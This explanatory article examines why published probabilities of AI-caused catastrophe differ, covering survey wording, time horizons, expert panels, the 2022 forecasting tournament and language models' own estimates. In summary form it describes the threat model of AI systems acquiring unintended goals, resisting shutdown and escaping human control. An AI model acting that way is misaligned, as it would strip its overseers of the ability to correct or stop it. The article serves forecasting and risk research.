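# How robust are probability estimates of AI catastrophe? Why forecasters differ and what would change their numbers

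## What these probabilities mean and how far apart they are

Published estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe range from well under 1% to above 99%. Such an estimate, informally called p(doom), is one person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects or control. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

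On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, backed him that night. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, an estimate that reached a very large audience. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers think what they are building might wipe out humanity or lead to "similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes all three posts, which make different claims. Only Hubinger gives a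 probability, and it covers the period to 2036, whereas Coxon's deadline is about 2030. Marks also counts outcomes other than extinction.

Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Researchers at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI supported the warning, while a Pentagon official dismissed it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that many people read Hubinger's post as a blunder or as fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The marketing charge fits Coxon poorly, because he told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested. It is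 more plausible for people who stayed, though a motive for giving a number does not make the number wrong. Fewer people noticed that Hubinger called the risk from present models low, as the British radio station Gaydio reported. His 10% estimate concerns later systems, which AI itself may help to build.

### What a probability of catastrophe is

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected to the number but not to the warning itself. Gold pointed out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one, and described such figures as "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment". A reader who hears "10%" from a company's head of alignment science will assume it rests on evidence that does not exist.

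It is fair to call these probabilities guesses, and some of the people who give them do. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found modern AI, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

A subjective probability is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who gives catastrophe a probability of 10% considers it as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Subjective probabilities are usually defined through bets, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. The figure describes what a person believes, and a sincere belief can still rest on very little evidence. Numbers do make beliefs easier to compare. "A serious risk" might mean 1% to one speaker and 40% to another, and without numbers they might not notice that they disagree. Gold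 accepts that numbers help people compare and update their beliefs, but objects to announcing them in public as if they were expert measurements.

Hinton seems to use his own number in yet another way, as a warning. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure rested on neither science nor research. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. A figure of 10% would serve that purpose as well as 20%, so the difference between them means little.

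Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1:9. Odds are easy to update on new evidence. A forecaster multiplies them by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose a forecaster at 10% learns something three times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. Odds also make differences near 0% and 100% easier to see than percentages do. A move from 99% to 99.99% is less than one percentage point, but it raises the odds about a hundredfold, from 99:1 to 9,999:1.

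A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Take a forecaster who sees an even chance of superintelligence by 2050, a 20% chance of catastrophe if it comes, and no chance otherwise. The overall figure is then

P(catastrophe) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 10%.

This forecaster could honestly tell one interviewer 20% and another 10%. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, made a conditional claim. He expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and most people could then die. His unconditional claim is milder. He sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. A headline that dropped the condition from his first claim would misreport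 it as a forecast of what will happen.

The horizon is the date by which the event must happen. A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. If the same yearly risk continued until 2050, the total would be roughly 22%. The risk may not be spread evenly, and someone who expects one dangerous transition would concentrate it around the time of that transition. But readers can't make even these rough conversions if an estimate has no horizon.

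Estimates may also refer to different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates catastrophic risks, which harm roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential risks, which don't allow recovery. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. "Doom" can mean any of these, depending on who is speaking.

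### The estimates side by side

The best-documented group forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) looked for the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Of these experts, 339 completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Forty-one of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range forecasting questions, and 1,400 members of the American public.

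The experts who responded differ somewhat from those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement about how to do the most good, made up 28% of respondents and 14% of those invited. (This count includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk.) Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the overall results barely changed. But those early surveys asked about AI's progress and adoption, and ties to the safety movement may affect those forecasts less than forecasts of catastrophe.

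Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. In its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. They gave 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 for a catastrophe from any cause, so AI accounts for about half of the catastrophic risk they see. The same panel thought smaller-scale harm from AI was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

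Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports these unconditional forecasts alongside four leading language models' answers to a similar question. A much larger group of 2,778 AI researchers answered a vaguer question about "extremely bad outcomes" in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, summarised in EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*. The table compares these groups with five individuals: Hubinger, Hinton, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs and is the best-known sceptic of the five.

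| Who | Event | Horizon | Estimate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | "Doom", not further defined | None given | 99.99% | Cited September 2026 | Scribner |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | 2025 | Axios |
| Hinton | Human extinction | Coming decades | 10–20% | October 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | September 2026 | Axios |
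| AI researchers (median) | "Extremely bad outcomes" | None given | About 5% | 2023 | EA Crux Project |
| Language models (median of four) | AI-caused death of at least 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% | September 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts | AI-caused death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% | May–June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
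| LeCun | "Doom", not further defined | None given | No figure; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Cited September 2026 | Scribner |

Reading only the table's estimate column is misleading because the estimates can refer to different events. Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going very badly, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The second version narrows the event to one of its worst cases and adds a deadline, so comparing it with LEAP's 5% overstates the disagreement.

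Between Hubinger and the LEAP experts, though, accounting for the difference in wording widens the gap. He forecasts a narrower event (everyone dies, rather than a tenth of humanity) over a shorter period (ten years rather than twenty-four). Any extinction within ten years would also count as a global catastrophe by 2050 under LEAP's definition, so his probability for LEAP's event must be at least as high as the figure he gave, which is more than five times the experts' 2%. The difference in wording therefore can't explain the gap, and he and the typical panellist disagree about how likely catastrophe is.

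They may also disagree about when the danger is greatest. The experts' three figures imply a nearly constant yearly risk, between 0.06% and 0.09% in every period up to 2100. Hubinger's figure implies more than 1% a year in this decade. The language models' figures fall in between, and their implied yearly risk is highest between 2031 and 2050, at nearly 0.3%. The experts' nearly constant risk looks more like an ongoing hazard than a forecast built around the arrival of one dangerous technology. It could also be an artefact, since medians at three separate dates need not match the curve of any single expert.

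Yampolskiy's odds, at the top of the table, are 9,999 to 1 in favour of doom. The LEAP experts' odds by 2100 are 1 to 19. If the two concerned the same event, moving from the experts' odds to Yampolskiy's would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 190,000, and it is hard to imagine a single discovery providing that.

At the bottom of the table, some entries have no number. LeCun compares the risk with that of nuclear war, but we can't turn that into a probability without knowing how likely he thinks nuclear war is. Huang rejects Hinton's number without giving his own. Sceptics who think estimating these probabilities is unscientific have good reason not to do it, but as a result a list of famous individuals will lean towards the worried, and the low estimates come mostly from panels.

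### Three senses of "robust"

Such a number could be robust in several senses, and what follows tests all of them. In the first sense, an estimate is robust if the same person gives the same answer when the question describes the same event in different words or asks for odds instead of a percentage. This may be the hardest test to pass for very small probabilities of events that nobody has seen.

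A second kind of robustness is resilience, which means that new evidence would move the number little. Two people can both say 50%, one about a coin that has come up heads in half of a thousand tosses and the other about a match between two unknown teams. One more toss would barely move the first estimate, but a single result could move the second a lot. Estimates of AI catastrophe look more like the match, but some have hardly moved. Hinton gave about 10% in 2023, raised it a year later, and still said 10–20% in October 2026. Over roughly the same period, his estimate of when the danger might come shortened a great deal. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that he told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to think of 30 to 50 years, later of 10 to 20, and now of ten years or less. An outsider can't tell from a number's stability alone whether the evidence behind it is strong or the number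 was never closely tied to evidence.

In the third sense, an estimate is robust if different people using different methods arrive at about the same number. The estimates in the table agree poorly overall, though those from experts and language models are within a factor of about three of each other at every horizon. That agreement would be stronger evidence if the two groups were independent, but the models learn from human writing, so they are at best partly independent. Four public figures who all give estimates between 10% and 20% may also have heard one another's estimates. Even perfect agreement would leave each forecaster's own uncertainty, which accounted for 49% of the total variation in LEAP's early forecasts when Murphy and colleagues broke it down. Disagreement between forecasters accounted for the other 51%.

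## How the wording, the time span and the people asked change the number

Arithmetic can correct for some of the differences caused by the choice of event and deadline. To check for the rest, researchers have to ask people the same question in different words and see whether the answers change.

### Matching the event and the deadline

Extinction is the narrowest event in common use. Anyone's probability of extinction sets a minimum for their probability of "extinction or permanent disempowerment", just as Evan Hubinger's figure sets a minimum for his probability of a global catastrophe. But neither global catastrophe nor disempowerment includes the other. A pandemic designed with AI's help could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in control of their future, and a takeover could end human control without killing anyone. A forecaster who mostly fears a bloodless takeover could consistently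 give 2% to global catastrophe and 30% to disempowerment.

Grey and Segerie also list the collapse of civilisation among the usual meanings of "doom", and some definitions are looser still. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that estimates tend to be especially high when the question is whether humanity will fall short of its full potential, because people are unlikely to set things up perfectly. The commenter had given a 65% probability to outcomes that they guessed many reputable colleagues would put at 10%.

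For converting between deadlines, the simplest assumption is again a constant rate. If the probability over one decade is p, the probability over n decades is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

About 7.4 decades remain until the end of 2100. If the risk per decade were constant, Hubinger's 10% within ten years would become 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%, by 2100. The 5% that LEAP's experts gave for 2100 would become 1 − 0.95^(1/7.4), or about 0.7%, per decade. The two estimates would then differ by a factor of about 14 over a decade, or 11 over the rest of the century, compared with a factor of two between the original figures. They also concern different events.

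A constant rate is unrealistic, though, if most of the danger comes around the time much more capable systems arrive. If people get through that period with systems they can control, Hubinger's figure for 2100 might be little higher than 10%. If every new generation of systems brings the same danger, 54% is about right. We can't tell from his one number which he expects.

Language models' forecasts also imply that the annual risk changes over time. On the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the same four models give a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within twelve months. They give a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030, which implies an average of about 0.14% a year after the first year, or about fourteen times the first year's risk.

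### Four questions to the same researchers

The largest test of wording among AI researchers is the survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023 of people who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. AI Impacts asked all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Each respondent also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

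| What the researchers estimated | Assumption or deadline | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | High-level machine intelligence will exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
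| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so estimates for it should be no higher than estimates for AI advances in general. The median was twice as high. People often find a specific story more probable than the broader event that contains it, and that may have happened here. But the medians exaggerate the difference, because researchers tend to answer in round numbers and a few different answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. The share giving at least 10% was 51% for loss of control and 47% for AI advances in general, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of this size.

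AI Impacts added the version with the 100-year deadline in 2023. The deadline lowered the share of researchers giving at least 10% by six percentage points but did not change the median. Perhaps most researchers think any danger would come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

The mean estimate was 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome on the question about high-level machine intelligence, but 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment on the general question. This is strange because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. The first question also assumed that such machines will exist, which should raise the estimate unless a world without them is more dangerous, while the general question assumed nothing. The difference is likely due to the format. The first question had respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, so they had to take every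 point for disaster away from another outcome, whereas the general question asked only about extinction or disempowerment. The familiar 5% for "extremely bad outcomes" also assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, though summaries often leave this out.

All of these differences are much smaller than the disagreement among people who read the same sentence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. A minority gave very high estimates, so the mean is 16% while the median is 5%, and a writer could correctly report either number as the researchers' estimate. Some respondents may have read "severe disempowerment" more broadly than others, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a wide range, so most of the disagreement looks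 real.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about advanced AI, but people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

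Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive depend much more on the wording. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the matching years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The first group put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Respondents also expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but at every occupation only by 2116, though an occupation is arguably a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why these dates differ, but only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. All of this uncertainty carries over to any estimate of the risk by 2050 that is calculated from the chance that powerful AI exists by then.

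Researchers' estimates of the probability of disaster have changed less than their timelines. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of 524 researchers in 2019 and got a median of 2%. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still called the 2023 survey the most recent large one.

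### Percentages and "1 in X"

Changing the format of a question can change the public's answers by a factor of hundreds of thousands. As part of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected long-range forecasts from superforecasters and domain experts, Karger and colleagues also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, participants from the same sample first saw ten examples of known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for AI-caused extinction was now 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

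Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, but has no figure in mind, will look for the place on the scale that means "very unlikely". That is 1 or 2 on a percentage scale, and 1 in some tens of millions after reading about lightning and presidents. Either answer may mean little more than "very unlikely", so 1 in 30 million isn't necessarily what the public believes.

The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we don't know which mattered more. A better experiment would show one group the same examples as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%, and ask another group for odds after showing them only common events. It would also include experts and superforecasters, whom the follow-up left out. The effect on them is probably much smaller, because they are more used to small probabilities and many had opinions before anyone asked. But even a hundredfold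 drop, rather than the 600,000-fold drop in the follow-up, would turn an expert's 3% into 0.03%.

Grace and colleagues think their respondents' quantitative training may have partly protected them. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, which is the opposite of what one would expect if experience with small probabilities pushed estimates down.

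### A share of votes is not a probability

In LEAP's first survey, the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, they expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. The organisers at first wrongly reported these shares as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

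Critics pointed out that a forecast of the panel's votes is different from a probability. Suppose one panelist is sure that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone would choose "rapid", and expects that otherwise nobody would. Both could answer 23%, although the first sees almost no chance of progress that most people would call rapid. The second might also answer 0%, because that is the most likely share of votes. The share equals the probability only if the whole panel would agree about what had happened and the forecaster reports an average over the possible outcomes.

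One of the researchers behind the panel defended the design, arguing that whether progress was "rapid" has no objective answer and that a future vote at least gives the organisers something to score and reward. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the answers still aren't probabilities, and the organisers have since rewritten the result as a share of votes.

Another complaint was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot, including AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The researcher replied that under the "best matching" wording the slow scenario also covers slower worlds, and that some respondents thought it had already come true. Respondents evidently disagreed about AI in 2025 as well as in 2030.

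The panel's forecasts of catastrophe don't have this flaw, because the experts gave them as probabilities. But it is a mistake to multiply the 23%, which they didn't give as a probability, by a probability of catastrophe given rapid progress.

### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took the survey. On the general question, 47% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If people with that view had been three times as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about 23%. A bias that strong seems unlikely, because the invitation gave few hints about the contents, the organisers paid participants, and only about a tenth of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI. People who dropped out partway matter even less. In the worst case described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the least worried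 5% never reached the end and another 5% skipped their second extinction question, but the medians are still 5%.

In smaller studies, the choice of respondents can determine the result. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, of whom about 10% responded, and analysed answers from 111 experts, who rated nine statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). On the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57 and AI safety researchers 1.57. The safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. The overall average was 3.13, slightly towards agreement. A sample split evenly between safety researchers and academics would have averaged 2.4, and Field could have reported that experts, on average, disagreed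 with the statement.

Asking for agreement instead of a probability leaves even more room for interpretation. In Field's survey 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both, which they could reasonably do. But a journalist could cite the first figure alone to show that experts are worried, or the second to show that they are not.

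Field also found a disagreement that better wording would not remove. The experts' answers formed two clusters. One group sees future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other expects advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first group tended to know less about safety research, and Field suggests that this unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism. The evidence for that is thin, because the correlation between knowing one central concept in AI safety and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, and people who already worry about AI probably read more about it. Field also gave respondents a short text to read, chosen at random from four, and their opinions barely changed.

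In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience a version of the 2023 survey's general question. The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the AI researchers.

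People who attend an event for a book with that title are not typical, and this probably explains much of the gap. The question was also different, because Kestin and Soares told the audience to assume that AI companies would carry on largely without outside interference. Someone who sees an even chance of an intervention that removes the risk might answer 50% with that assumption and 25% without it. The audience had to choose among seven ranges, with "roughly a coin flip" in the middle and a single option below 5%, while the AI researchers could enter any number. AI had also progressed for more than two years between the two surveys. These data are not enough to determine how much each difference contributed.

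After the event the median was in the 60–80% range, but 61% of the 89 people who answered both times gave the same answer, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, but an estimate that rises by 12 points after about an hour of talk and discussion has little resilience.

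### Language models as respondents

In November 2026 Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate but raised the upper end of the range it gave as plausible.

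The median forecast from AIRO's four models was 6% by 2050, with individual forecasts ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models' 12.3% by 2100 is close to Kauk's 10%, but the two figures are hard to compare because Kauk asked about a different event and set no deadline.

AIRO also includes a conditional forecast. Each model predicted the best score any AI system would have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. It then estimated the risk again, assuming faster progress than it expected, with a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction. This modest assumption noticeably raised the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, by a factor of 1.42 to roughly 0.67%. The models had no well-known survey result to copy for this question, so the factor may reveal more about how they connect capability with danger than another estimate near 10% would.

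Agreement among models is weak confirmation because their errors are probably similar. Their training data overlap and may well include the published surveys, and 18% of the explanations that Kauk collected mention surveys, experts, researchers or the like. Developers' alignment training may also push the answers in the same direction. If the errors of n estimates have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as the average of

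n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are worth about two.

Nobody knows the real correlation. The standard deviation of the models' answers fell from 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 to 3.4 among later ones. Newer models might agree more because they understand the subject better or because they share more training data. Kauk suggests testing this by training models without the published estimates and seeing whether they still answer about 10%.

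## Base rates, long arguments and forecasting records

Before considering any argument about AI, a forecaster can estimate a base rate, which is how often similar things have ended in catastrophe. That rate depends on what counts as similar.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Sceptics often start from earlier technologies. Steam engines, electricity, aircraft and computers all alarmed some people, and none of them killed a tenth of humanity within five years. When there are no disasters to count, statisticians sometimes use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability of disaster in the next case as

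1 / (n + 2),

where n is the number of earlier cases without one. Someone who counts ten technologies as important as electricity gets 1/12, or about 8%. Someone who counts a thousand ordinary inventions gets 0.1%. The rule also starts by treating every rate of disaster from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This is too gloomy for most technologies, and with only ten cases it largely determines the answer. A clean record is therefore compatible with very different starting numbers.

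Earlier technologies also didn't pursue goals or help design their successors. Nuclear weapons may be the closest match, because their builders knew how many people they could kill. They have existed for about eighty years without causing a global catastrophe, yet the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament described below put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%. Evidently the superforecasters don't think that record means the danger is close to zero.

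Forecasts of AI catastrophe are also often compared with past predictions of doom. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he was wrong. Such failures are evidence about people who predict disaster, since plenty of survivors could have confirmed a correct prediction. But nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of extinction, so people will always find that every such prediction has failed, whether the risk was high or low. Some predictions also fail because people act on the warning. The record is a good reason to distrust someone who predicts disaster if you know nothing else about them, but it can't replace examining their reasons.

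Concerned forecasters often compare AI with a more capable species. The extinction rate this comparison implies for less capable species depends on which ones are counted. Counting only other human species suggests a rate near 100%, since the Neanderthals and all the others disappeared as modern humans spread across the world. But of more than 6,000 mammal species, all less capable than humans in the relevant sense, fewer than 100 have gone extinct since 1500. Many of the rest survive only where people leave them habitat. The comparison therefore supports a high probability of disempowerment better than a high probability of extinction.

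The comparison with Neanderthals also leaves out that they didn't design modern humans. AI developers choose how to train their systems, and they can test them and decide not to release them. Animals compete for food and territory because natural selection favoured those that did, but an AI system will have such drives only if its training produces them. The comparison applies only if AI becomes more capable than people and acts on its own goals, so a forecaster still has to estimate how likely that is.

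Of the two groups that Field found among AI experts, the one that sees future AI as a tool would naturally compare it to technologies, and the one that expects it to develop drives would compare it to species. If a forecaster takes 1% from the technology comparison and 50% from the species comparison, then giving the species comparison a weight of 2%, 10% or 40% produces an overall estimate of 2%, 6% or 21%. That range covers most of the distance between LEAP's experts and Geoffrey Hinton. Forecasters can't get the weight from history, because choosing it takes an argument about what AI will be like.

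### How much to trust a long argument

The usual argument for a high estimate is that AI systems will become more capable than people, some will have goals their developers didn't intend, those systems will resist being switched off, and people will fail to stop them. Sceptics can put a probability on each step, but that only covers the doubts they know about. They also worry that the argument depends on steps nobody has noticed, or that words such as "goal" change meaning between steps. Mathematicians can rely on long proofs because they can check every line, but nobody can check an argument about systems that don't exist yet that way. Its persuasiveness is weak evidence that it's right, because clever people can construct persuasive arguments for many false conclusions.

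Concerned forecasters reply that an event without precedent has no base rate, so people can only anticipate it by argument. In 1940, before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls concluded from theory that a small amount of uranium would be enough for one. They were right that a bomb was feasible, but they greatly underestimated how much uranium it needed. Both sides can use this example. Theory correctly predicted something new, but Frisch and Peierls had laboratory measurements of uranium, and researchers have no equally well-understood quantities for the goals of future AI systems.

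The concerned side also denies that its argument is a single chain of steps. In Hadshar's summary of the tournament's debates, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, participants listed bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible mechanisms, and some pointed out that an AI system might need to succeed only once. Sceptics answered that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. But the sceptics' argument also has steps, since it may require effective regulation, or developers to keep AI away from critical systems even when using it would be much more efficient.

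If a forecaster doubts the argument, the estimate should fall back towards the base rate, not to zero, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Let s be the probability that the argument is right in its essentials, a the risk if it is, and b the risk otherwise. Then

P(catastrophe) = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 80% if the argument is right (a) and 1% if it is wrong (b). A forecaster who gives the argument only a 10% chance of being right (s) then arrives at 8.9%. To stay below 2%, the forecaster has to be about 99% sure that the argument is wrong, and to reach 50%, has to think it more likely right than wrong. Many sceptics would say that 99% is reasonable for an untested argument of this length. Nobody has a good count of how often such arguments have turned out to be right, so neither side can settle s from past records.

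### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put sceptics and concerned forecasters in the same discussions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risks. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

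*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes the four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions online, in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the four stages.

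The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for persuasive written arguments. Questions about later years, up to 2100, would resolve too late to score this way, so the organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

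Hadshar reports these medians for AI, where the experts are the AI specialists only:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
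| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimates of AI risk by 2100 are about six times as high as the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction. The groups also disagreed about risk from all causes combined. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

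The institute found the widest gap on AI and the narrowest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. The ranking changes when the gaps are measured as ratios. Nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55% and superforecasters put it at 0.074%, which is also a factor of about seven. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk from advanced biotechnology 140 times higher than the superforecasters' forecasts do. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. So part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile civilisation is, and evidence about AI alone won't resolve that part. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, sceptics in the institute's research generally see the world as more resilient and expect gradual change.

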